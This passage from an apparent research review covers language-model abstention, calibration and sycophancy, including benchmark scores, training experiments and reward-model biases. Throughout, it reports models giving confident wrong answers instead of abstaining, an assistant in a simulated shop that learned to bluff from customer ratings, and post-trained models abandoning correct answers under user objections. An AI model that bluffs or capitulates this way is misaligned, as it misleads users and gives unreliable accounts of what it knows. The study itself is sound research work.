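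| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence above which answering pays | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Before this training, both models chose "I don't know" about 7% of the time when they had the option. They stopped choosing it when the reward for abstaining was −0.5. Each question had four possible answers, so a random guess is right 25% of the time, and abstaining never earns a higher reward on average than guessing. This is good evidence that the reward can remove abstention as well as create it.

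Useful abstention was harder to produce. At a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Granite declined every question. This was better than always answering, which would have scored slightly below zero on average, but it wasn't the best available policy. At a reward of 0, the model had still answered about a fifth of the questions and got 71% of those right, which was accurate enough to justify answering them even at a reward of 0.3.

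Qwen did better. Its errors fell from 32.5% of all questions, when it had no option to abstain, to 10.3%, and the share of its attempted answers that were correct rose from about 68% to 82%. But its correct answers also fell, from 67.5% of all questions to 48%. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so any of these figures could be off by several points.

Granite's results on open-ended mathematics problems were worse. The original model abstained on just 0.03% of them, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and the model did not learn to abstain. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned Granite on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%.

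That halves the original model's error rate of 50%. However, reinforcement learning without the extra examples had produced 66% right and 34% wrong. Compared with that result, teaching abstention reduced wrong answers by 8 percentage points but also reduced correct answers by 31. The two runs used slightly different rewards, which may account for some of the gap. Choosing the examples more carefully, by putting "I don't know" only on questions the model had got wrong, did not help. That version ended up with 21% right and 34% wrong. The researchers think it abstained too often after fine-tuning, about 60% of the time, to recover. Larger models may be better at telling which questions to decline, and could lose far fewer correct answers.

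### Scores in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, subtracts a model's percentage of wrong answers from its percentage of right ones. Abstaining carries no penalty, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 50%. When the benchmark launched, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

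Scores have since risen a lot. On a later leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67.

Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, so its net score of 67 means that it answers about 12% wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right, a share that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, so a leading model can decline much more often instead of answering wrongly. A low rate is not impressive on its own, though, because a model can achieve it by declining nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a model with about a billion parameters had the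 lowest rate on the earlier version of the test, at 1%.

The net score depends on how many points each error loses. A hypothetical model that got 68% right with a hallucination rate of 4% would be wrong on 1.3% of questions, and would tie with Fable 5.2 on 67. If each error lost 3 points instead of 1, that model would score 64 and Fable 5.2 would score 43. Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly, but someone who cannot check the answers might prefer the other model.

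### Would users accept more abstention?

Kalai and colleagues offer no evidence on this. They cite OpenAI's guidelines for its models, which rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify how much worse a wrong answer is. Users rarely specify this either. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions, and people who saw a model decline that often in ordinary use might well switch to one that always answered. But SimpleQA tests obscure facts, so the rate in ordinary use would probably be lower.

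A model can also do more than answer or decline. It can write "sometime in autumn" when it doesn't know the date, ask what the user means, or give its best guess, marked as one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories are too simple to cover such replies. Users might find these replies easier to accept, but a grader has to decide how much credit each deserves.

If users dislike "I don't know", better benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive to bluff. The assistant in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop learned to bluff from customer satisfaction alone. A developer who penalised wrong answers in testing but still trained on users' ratings could therefore end up with a model that bluffs in the same way.

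## Does later training damage a model's calibration?

Post-training usually makes a model overconfident. Researchers disagree about which stage does most of the damage, partly because they measure different kinds of confidence.

### Why predicting text favours calibration

Suppose a model chooses between two answers on many similar questions, and its choice is right 60% of the time. If it gives its choice a probability of 80%, its average loss is

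$$-0.6\ln 0.8-0.4\ln 0.2\approx 0.78$$

If it gives 60% instead, the average loss is 0.67, the lowest possible. At 40%, which is too cautious, the loss is 0.75. An overconfident model can therefore lower its loss by making its probabilities less extreme, without learning any new facts.

The argument applies directly when the answer is one letter of a multiple-choice question, because the loss applies to tokens. In open conversation, however, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and the loss treats these as different strings. Good probabilities for each next token don't guarantee that the total probability of all the Paris answers matches how often Paris is right.

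Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether models are calibrated on the meanings of their answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often the most common answer is right.

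Nakkiran and colleagues also worked out when to expect this. If a model's most likely answer is right less often than its confidence implies, the model could lower its loss by making every wording of that answer a little less likely. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any adjustment that is easy to learn, which is plausible but unproved. To make the adjustment, the network has to change the probabilities for its first token, so before it writes anything it must be able to estimate roughly how likely it is to answer Paris, though not whether Paris is correct.

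The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer immediately. It makes no such prediction for models trained on rewards, or for models that reason first and can't predict their answer beforehand. The results of more than 650 tests on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters mostly fit this pattern. Even the small base models were well calibrated. On mathematics, base models were calibrated when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned step by step. For grade-school problems, the most common answer after reasoning was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the others.

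To test the mechanism more directly, the researchers trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, how a base model's answers would be distributed. Where the add-on predicted well, the base model tended to be well calibrated. But the theory covers only questions that resemble the pretraining text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect good calibration on a test built from popular misconceptions, which many writers state with full confidence.

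### Where the damage appears

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues ran a quick check on a model trained with RLHF and found it very miscalibrated. Dividing every logit by a temperature of 2.5 before the softmax largely corrected this. With two options, that lowers a 99% probability for one of them to 86%. The same temperature worked on several tests, which suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the model's preferences more than it had reordered them.

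OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes plots of the model's calibration before and after post-training. Researchers, including Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, still cite these plots as evidence that later training damages calibration. The two versions of GPT-4 were about equally accurate on the multiple-choice exam questions that OpenAI tried, so lost knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference in calibration.

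Newer open models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It tests each post-trained model with and without the turn markers of its chat format. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of the probabilities for the answer letters.

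| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Accuracy rose in every case, but post-training added an average of 0.13 to the calibration error, and the chat format added another 0.03. The effect varied widely between model families. Llama 3.1 70B lost little calibration, while Gemma 3 4B ended up with nearly seven times its base model's error. "Post-training" covers very different recipes, so a single verdict on it can't be very useful.

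To separate the effects of the stages, researchers need checkpoints saved between them. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) plotted the calibration of OLMo 2 on trivia questions after successive stages of post-training, and concluded that the different methods all impair it. If so, the damage starts during fine-tuning, before training uses any reward. Nakkiran and colleagues found less damage from fine-tuning. In a family built on Mistral 7B, the version with SFT alone stayed better calibrated than the version that went on to DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. Their theory allows for this, because DPO replaces the log loss that SFT keeps.

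The two teams measured different things, which may explain part of their disagreement. Tan and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. A tuned model that has learned to answer in one standard sentence will give most of those tokens a high probability, even when its probability for the fact itself is low. Counting how often 50 answers agree in meaning avoids that problem. SFT could still harm calibration, because log loss rewards calibration only on text like the training text, and a small set of polished answers does not closely resemble trivia questions and answers.

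The evidence looks better for post-training at its final stage. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compared Tülu and OLMo models before and after their last round of reinforcement learning. In 13 tests on questions with no hint in the prompt, no change in confidence was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the tests used only questions that both versions answered correctly, so they could not detect growing confidence in wrong answers, which is the kind that misleads people. The last round also changed only 1.8% of the stored parameters in the 70-billion-parameter Tülu model.

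There are exceptions outside plain text. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images and found that fine-tuning improved calibration more often than it hurt it.

### How reward models come to favour confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked four open models to state their confidence in their answers on a scale from 0 to 10. The two trained only with SFT used much of the scale. Their counterparts, one trained with DPO and the other with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, gave mostly high scores.

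They then looked for the cause in the reward models. They took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better and appended a random confidence score to each. When the two answers were identical and only the scores differed, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the one with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had a confidence score of 0 to 3 and the worse one had a score of 7 to 10, the models rated the worse answer higher far more often than before. The standard training comparisons rarely contain confidence scores, so the reward models had never learned what the scores should mean. They probably carried over a general tendency to reward assured prose.

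The apparent preference for confident wording may be a dislike of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that one open reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.0, emphatic ones 0.8 and hedged ones −1.9. If those scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they correspond to a predicted probability of more than 99% that a judge would prefer the plain wording to the hedged one. Because emphatic statements also scored lower than plain ones, a model trained on this reward would learn to drop "I think" before it learned to write "undoubtedly".

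Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. One retrains the reward model so that it prefers high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer without its confidence statement, $\Delta$ is a running average of such rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer one point below average loses 0.8 if the stated confidence was 90% and gains 0.8 if it was 10%. Both repairs lowered calibration error, and accuracy was about the same as under ordinary PPO or better. On grade-school mathematics, the retrained reward model cut the ECE of a Llama model by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7. Neither repair needs an answer key, which is convenient but also a weakness, because the stated confidence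 tracks the reward model's scores. If the reward model gives a common error a high score, the language model learns to state high confidence in that error.

### What automatic checks add

Training can also damage calibration when an answer key replaces human raters. Suppose a calibrated model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%. It would be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) if it sampled answers in those proportions, but 60% of the time if it always wrote A. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes it towards always writing A. Its probabilities and repeated samples would then both show A at 100%, even though A is right only 60% of the time.

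In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B further reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, and its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Whether calibration got worse depends on the measure. Across five sets of competition problems, accuracy rose from 49% to 60%, and the ECE of the token probabilities fell from 0.31 to 0.25 because accuracy had moved closer to the model's high confidence. But a version of the error that counts only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.36. Confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.80 to 0.75.

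Later training damages the calibration of stated confidence most on unfamiliar subjects. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with RLVR on mathematics. The ECE of its stated confidence barely changed on mathematics, from 0.208 to 0.211, but rose from 0.42 to 0.61 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, even though accuracy there improved slightly. On the mathematics problems, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.64 to 0.50, so it no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The reward did not depend on stated confidence, so training reinforced whatever confidence happened to accompany a right answer and never rewarded low confidence in a wrong one.

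### Limits of the base model's calibration

Base models are also poorly calibrated when they write their confidence as a percentage, so the contrast between a calibrated base model and an overconfident assistant is too simple. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage instead of reading probabilities, the base models had errors between 0.17 and 0.52, and the post-trained models did worse. Pretraining had not made the written percentages reliable, because log loss scores the probabilities inside the network. A percentage that the model writes is just more text, and people seldom write percentages that anyone has checked.

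Mathematics is another apparent counterexample. Ma and colleagues report calibration errors above 0.3 on competition problems for every "base" model they tested, but these models had already been through post-training. They were called "base" only because they were the starting point for the experiment. The real exception for base models comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that step-by-step reasoning made them underconfident.

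Tan and colleagues also give evidence against their own starting point. They had base models score answers written by post-trained models. On one set of trivia questions, this cut the ECE from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.21 to 0.03 for OLMo 2. On three other sets of factual questions, the ECE stayed between 0.16 and 0.32. Base models are better calibrated on these answers than the assistants made from them, but they aren't always well calibrated.

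### What survives in the trained model

Several results suggest that much of the information needed for good calibration survives post-training and can be recovered from the assistant itself. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after the researchers fitted a temperature to the latter. Tan and colleagues trained a single linear layer to turn the assistant's final activations into those of its base model, without using data on which answers were right. For Llama 3.1 8B on the easier trivia questions, confidence read through that layer had an ECE of 0.04, almost as good as the base model's.

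Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a method that needs fewer resources. They showed a post-trained model a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The same answer appeared in the assistant's turn in one version and in the user's turn in the other. The models were more confident when it appeared in the assistant's turn. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers compared the probabilities of "True" and "False", and 27 points when the model chose a phrase such as "very high". Sycophancy alone would have made the models more confident in the user's answer.

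Presenting the answer as the user's also reduced calibration error, by 0.10 on average with the true-or-false method. Both Llama models became about as well calibrated as their base versions, or slightly better. Some models still had much higher error than their base versions. Gemma 3 4B's error fell from 0.65 to about 0.40, compared with 0.02 for its base model.

It is also weaker evidence that the knowledge survived than it looks. If a model is too confident about everything, lowering all its confidences will improve both ECE and the Brier score, even if it is no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. To show that the information is intact, the user's version would also have to rank right answers above wrong ones better than the assistant's version does. The linear layer has a similar weakness, though it was at least trained to reproduce the base model's confidence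 in each answer.

### Training calibration back

The obvious remedy is to reward calibration. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025, has the model state a confidence $c$ after its answer and pays

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability $p$ does best by stating $c=p$, and its expected reward is then $p^2$. If it is right 60% of the time and admits it, it earns 0.36 on average, but if it claims 95%, it earns only 0.24. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, it can't profit from giving bad answers with honest modesty. On paper, accuracy and calibration do not compete.

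In practice, training a model to be better calibrated sometimes lowers its accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR reduced the expected calibration error of stated confidence on their competition problems from 0.37 under plain RLVR to 0.14. Average accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 57.4% for plain RLVR when the model also had to state its confidence and 60.4% when it didn't. The loss was larger on one hard set, where accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. They argue that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model because the update that most improves accuracy also raises confidence. Their own method, which rewards the reasoning and the confidence statement separately, reached a calibration error of 0.13 with 60.8% accuracy.

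Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, asks the model for one confidence estimate before it reasons and another after it answers. The first should match the share of several attempts at the question that succeed, and the second should match whether this answer is right. For the 7-billion-parameter model, ECE on mathematics fell to 0.03, compared with 0.21 for plain RLVR and 0.09 for RLCR. Accuracy was 0.9 points lower than with plain RLVR, and 1.6 points lower for a 30-billion-parameter model. The mathematics figures are probably slightly better than they would be on new questions, because the researchers chose each method's best checkpoint using the same questions they report results for.

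On the science questions, which are a harder test, the larger model had a calibration error of only 0.025 under CALIBER. Its accuracy was 58%, close to the 60% of plain RLVR, whereas RLCR improved calibration but lowered accuracy to 43%. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets of the two estimates, calibration got worse on every test outside mathematics. Even with CALIBER, though, both models were far too confident on a set of obscure factual questions. They answered only about 5% correctly, and their calibration errors were 0.30 and 0.40.

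*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains why training with calibration rewards often stalls. Before this training, three open reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning adjusts each confidence value in proportion to how often the model already states it, so a model that almost never writes "30%" will hardly learn when 30% is right. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B was 39 percentage points less accurate on one mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

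Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning beforehand. The model attempts each question 50 times. The target confidence for each attempt is halfway between the share of attempts that succeeded and that attempt's own result, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. On a question solved 30% of the time, right attempts get a target of 65% and wrong ones 15%, so the average across all attempts is still 30%. The researchers then pick equal numbers of examples for every target value, so that the model practises the whole scale. The model learns to state low confidence on its wrong attempts, but it learns reasoning only from the right ones.

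| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 59% | 0.34 | 45% | 0.47 |
| RLVR | 64% | 0.32 | 44% | 0.52 |
| CalibSFT | 59% | 0.14 | 46% | 0.25 |
| RLCR | 65% | 0.14 | 44% | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67% | 0.09 | 46% | 0.18 |

The combination gave the lowest errors in the table and did not reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues got similar improvements with four other calibration rewards. Fine-tuning alone lowered the average error on other subjects, but it made the model's confidence there worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.66 to 0.61. The method needs questions that a program can grade, and 50 attempts at each. Even the best version had twice as much error outside mathematics as within it.

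### How the three explanations fare

The statistical account best explains how training affects calibration. It predicted that pretraining would produce calibrated probabilities and that grading only for right answers would reward unjustified certainty. Researchers have since changed the reward while keeping the same starting model and questions, and calibration changed too. The account explains less about why supervised fine-tuning would damage calibration, or why a model assigns more confidence to an answer when it appears in the model's own turn.

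If training for human approval makes models overconfident, overconfidence should jump at preference training, and it does in the Mistral, Llama and Tülu comparisons. Reward models also favour confident wording, which could explain the jump. But approval can't be the whole cause, because RLVR raises confidence without any raters, and in OLMo 2 overconfidence seems to begin before raters are involved.

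If pretraining supplies the behaviour and later training selects from it, base models should already be calibrated and the information should survive post-training. Both are roughly true of probabilities, but not of stated percentages. The extra confidence in the assistant's own answers also fits a character who is sure of itself, but the persona selection model did not specify in advance how sure the Assistant should be. The best support for the persona selection model comes from CalibSFT, where the same reward produced better calibration once the language model had a wider range of confidence statements to select from. But fine-tuning had to supply that range, because the models hardly ever stated low confidence on their own.

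## When in training do models start giving way to users?

Base models already shift their answers towards a claim in the prompt. Researchers disagree about when models start dropping an answer because the user objects, and about whether post-training makes them give way more often or less.

### An older conflict over base models

In 2022 Perez and colleagues asked Anthropic's models for opinions after a user had stated some views. Yao and colleagues recount that large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023 Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in base versions of Google's PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters. The sycophancy grew with model size, and instruction tuning increased it further.

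In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size* (2023), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist ran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's base models and found almost no effect. Davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, or 56.7% with a different ending to the prompt, compared with about 50% for a model that ignored the user. Only some of OpenAI's later, instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user more often than that. None of these companies had published its training text, so outsiders couldn't check whether it explained the difference. Researchers can now run better tests on open models with saved checkpoints.

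### Claims before the question and objections after the answer

In October 2026 Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of open models on four multiple-choice datasets. The checkpoints belong to five lineages, each made up of a base model and the versions developers trained from it. In one part, a sentence before the question named a wrong option, and the researchers ranked these sentences by how far they pushed the model.

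Every base model gave way more to a professor than to a stranger who is almost always wrong, and post-training largely preserved such differences. The researchers compared each base model with its released versions on ten pairs of sentences, such as a confident claim and a hesitant one. In 196 of 200 comparisons, the same sentence in the pair had the larger effect on both the base model and the released version.

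This hardly amounts to a judgment of credibility, though. The unreliable stranger moved the base models about as far as a sentence that merely mentioned the option. A professor moved them only about one logit further, which multiplies the odds of the named option by 2.7. The user's insistence also tended to outweigh a professor's plain statement. Post-training made the models give slightly less weight to unreliable sources. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, it also raised the effect of a professor or the user to between two and four logits above that of a mention, while the Llama 3.1 models stayed close to their base.

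The results were different when the model answered first and the user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Only three base models could be measured here, because OLMo 2's stopped answering with a letter. Those three mostly kept their right answers, dropping at most 20% at every level of firmness, except that Qwen2.5 dropped more of its least firm answers. Every post-trained checkpoint dropped more answers than its base. The released models dropped over half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. This was already true after SFT. DPO then reduced the problem in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every later stage.

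Base models don't always resist. They gave way more on a dataset whose questions had only two options, and Yao and colleagues cite work by Genadi and colleagues in which base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half their answers under a bare challenge. When the user named an alternative by replying "I think the answer is B", the Llama 3.1 base model also switched on about half the questions, however firm its first answer had been. Post-trained models switched on 61% to 100% of questions after this reply, but on only 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. The difference between base models that resist and assistants that give way is therefore clearest when the user objects without naming an alternative.

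### Capitulation before post-training

Huang and Cai studied 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from pretraining. They supplied the assistant's first verdict, so every checkpoint started from the same answer. In most lineages, models both deferred and capitulated before post-training began.

Olmo 3 7B changed most when instruction data entered the mix during midtraining. Within 2,000 steps, the rate at which it flipped its verdict rose from about 70% to 91% after an opposing opinion and fell from 46% to about 32% after a neutral remark. The extra flipping caused by an opposing opinion therefore rose from 24 to 59 percentage points. The model may simply have become better at following a conversation, which would make it keep its verdict after an irrelevant remark and change it after a relevant one. Deference barely changed when the user's opinion came in the same message as the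 question.

Other lineages showed different patterns. K2-Horizon 3.7B already capitulated at the first checkpoint measured and showed no trend over 53 checkpoints. Apertus 8B's score stayed low until SFT raised it from 0.10 to 0.27, even though its pretraining text had included instruction-style material. Instruction data in pretraining therefore doesn't guarantee capitulation. Huang and Cai also don't show that such data caused the rise in Olmo 3, because they compared published checkpoints and did not train a version without that data.

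Post-training then raised capitulation in some models and lowered it in others. The median change from base to released model was 0.11. In Olmo 3 7B, capitulation fell in the ordinary assistant and rose in the reasoning version, each by roughly 0.15 or less.

### Why the two studies disagree about capitulation

Much of the disagreement comes from what the user writes. Olmo 3's jump from 0.24 to 0.59 is for a stated opinion, which names the other verdict. Huang and Cai show that capitulation of this kind contains deference:

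$$S_{\text{op}}=\delta-(\kappa-\kappa_n)$$

Here $S_{\text{op}}$ is capitulation to an opposing opinion and $\delta$ is deference. The terms $\kappa$ and $\kappa_n$ measure how strongly the planted verdict still influences the model after a stated opinion and after the neutral remark, respectively. For the Olmo 3 7B base model, capitulation is 0.54 and deference is 0.42, so most of the capitulation is movement towards the view the user named. Yao and colleagues also find deference in base models. Bare challenges, which are closer to their "Are you sure?", had a smaller effect that appeared later, rising from −0.03 to 0.17 over the next 2,000 steps.

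A model may also drop a planted verdict more easily than its own. Huang and Cai plant both possible verdicts on every story, so the model often has to defend one it wouldn't have given, and dropping that verdict can be a correction. Yao and colleagues count only correct answers that the model itself gave.

The subject also matters, more for some models than for others. Huang and Cai repeated their test on 240 factual claims, again with planted verdicts. The table shows how much an opposing opinion increased flipping.

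| Base model | Before post-training | Released versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | Tülu 3: 0.12; Meta's Instruct: 0.22; Hermes 3: 0.25 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | Instruct: 0.50; Think: 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.20 | Tülu 3: 0.13; Meta's Instruct: 0.09; Hermes 3: 0.16 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.35 | Instruct: 0.29; Think: 0.33 |

On factual questions, the Llama 3.1 8B base model rarely gave way even to a stated opinion, which fits what Yao and colleagues found for bare objections. Olmo 3 7B, which saw instruction data before post-training, gave way far more often. Yao and colleagues did not test it, so their sample may make base models look more resistant than recent ones are. In the table, post-training also made the smaller models give way more often and the larger ones less often. When Huang and Cai used each model's chat format instead of plain speaker labels, the smaller models still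 gave way more often after post-training, but the larger models no longer changed consistently.

### When fewer flips only mean firmer answers

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that post-training usually makes models less likely to flip from a right answer to a wrong one. They tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on questions with one right answer and one plausible wrong one, keeping only questions that each model could answer. Models flipped in 17% of trials when a very unsure user favoured the wrong answer, 47% when the user was very sure, and 55% when the user was an expert. They flipped in under 1% when given social details, such as the user being a professor, without an endorsement of either answer.

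On the same questions, base models flipped 23.3% of the time and their post-trained versions 16.3%. The post-trained models' median lead for the right answer was 10.75 logits larger, but the same pressure moved them 2.67 logits further than it moved the base models. Relative to the usual size of each model's leads, there was no detectable difference in how far the pressure moved them. The flip rate fell by only 7 percentage points despite the much larger typical lead, because flips happen mostly on questions where the lead is small.

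Post-training made 17 of 23 base models more robust to their most damaging kind of pressure. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and some of these became much less robust. The matched comparison uses only 87 questions, so the average drop could differ somewhat on other subjects. Yao and colleagues add that a firmer model resists valid corrections as well as bad advice.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They tested seven misleading cues, including a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers and a fake earlier reply. The Llama 3.1 8B base model switched from the right answer to the suggested one on 11 prompts, while its post-trained version did so on about 5,950. Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.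 These counts also depend on how many questions each model got right without the cue. For OLMo 2, the researchers also report how often the model switched on questions it had got right, and this rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning.

This conflicts directly with Yao and colleagues' finding that post-trained models flip less than their base models when a claim comes before the question. Both teams tested four of the same model families, so the prompts and the choice of cues probably account for the difference, but neither study shows which feature matters.

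Qwen2.5 was the exception among Gupta and colleagues' base models. It flipped 5,580 times, while its post-trained version flipped about 3,680 times. Qwen2.5's developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. As with Olmo 3, assistant-style material may have affected the model before post-training, though we can't tell from this comparison.

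Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the base models' activations separated prompts on which the post-trained model had flipped from those on which it had resisted. They repeated the test without the cues as a control, since some questions are harder than others. Including a user's suggestion raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.70, while including the other cues raised it only from 0.52 to 0.54 on average. The base models' activations therefore reflected the suggestion, even though the models seldom followed it.

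### How preference pairs can transfer capitulation

The strongest evidence that preference training can increase capitulation comes from an experiment that changed the training data. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models 1,000 factual questions that all of them could answer, then objected in 11 ways. Olmo 3 7B gave up 12% of its right answers after SFT and 32% after DPO, and RLVR left the rate about the same. They did not test base models, so the results don't show how much models capitulated before SFT.

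In about half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the preferred answer comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected answer from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger Qwen model gives way to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. After training on only these pairs, Olmo 3 gave way at a rate of 35%. The rate fell to 0.6% when the preferred and rejected answers were swapped.

The preferred answers did not openly favour agreement. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact. None of those 11 showed the model dropping a right answer to please the user. An AI judge found that 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user. When only one answer in a pair accepted a user's false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time.

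DPO teaches a model the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, and that difference can include habits that no single example shows. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone increased capitulation less than half as much as DPO did. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible hardly reduced capitulation, which suggests that many examples each contribute a little.

Blank and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on pairs from 15 combinations of teacher models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' capitulation rates explained 76% of the variation in Olmo 3's rate. But larger teachers are often more capable and more prone to capitulate, so the correlation can't show whether Olmo 3 learned capitulation itself or something else about the larger teacher's answers that leads to it.

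DPO doesn't always increase capitulation. Tülu 3's capitulation rate fell slightly during DPO on its original preference pairs, which used answers from many models and GPT as the judge. The rate more than doubled when the researchers retrained Tülu 3 on answers from the two Qwen models. Reporting a single result for all "preference training" would hide this difference.

### Which questions a model yields on

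Two models can have similar average scores but give way on different questions. Hermes 3 and Meta's Instruct model were both trained from Llama 3.1 8B. For the story about peanuts in a friend's cookies, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a flip from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3 and from 0.49 to 0.60 in the Instruct model.

Huang and Cai tested where such patterns come from. For every question, they measured how much an opposing opinion raised the log-odds of a flip, and they call the full set of these values an item map. They then tried to predict a released model's map from another checkpoint. They began with that checkpoint's answers without pressure, because some verdicts are unstable anyway, and then added its own map. The gain is the share of the remaining squared error that the map removes on questions the predictor has not seen:

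$$I=1-\frac{\text{error with unpressured answers and map}}{\text{error with unpressured answers alone}}$$

For Tülu 3 8B, the base model's map removes 3% of the remaining error, the SFT checkpoint's map removes 44%, and the DPO checkpoint's map removes 85%. The map from Meta's Instruct model, which was trained from the same base, removes 19%. The 85% is not very surprising, because only the last round of reinforcement learning separates the DPO checkpoint from the released model. The rise from 3% to 44% is stronger evidence that post-training sets the pattern. Across 29 lineages, the median for base models was also 3%.

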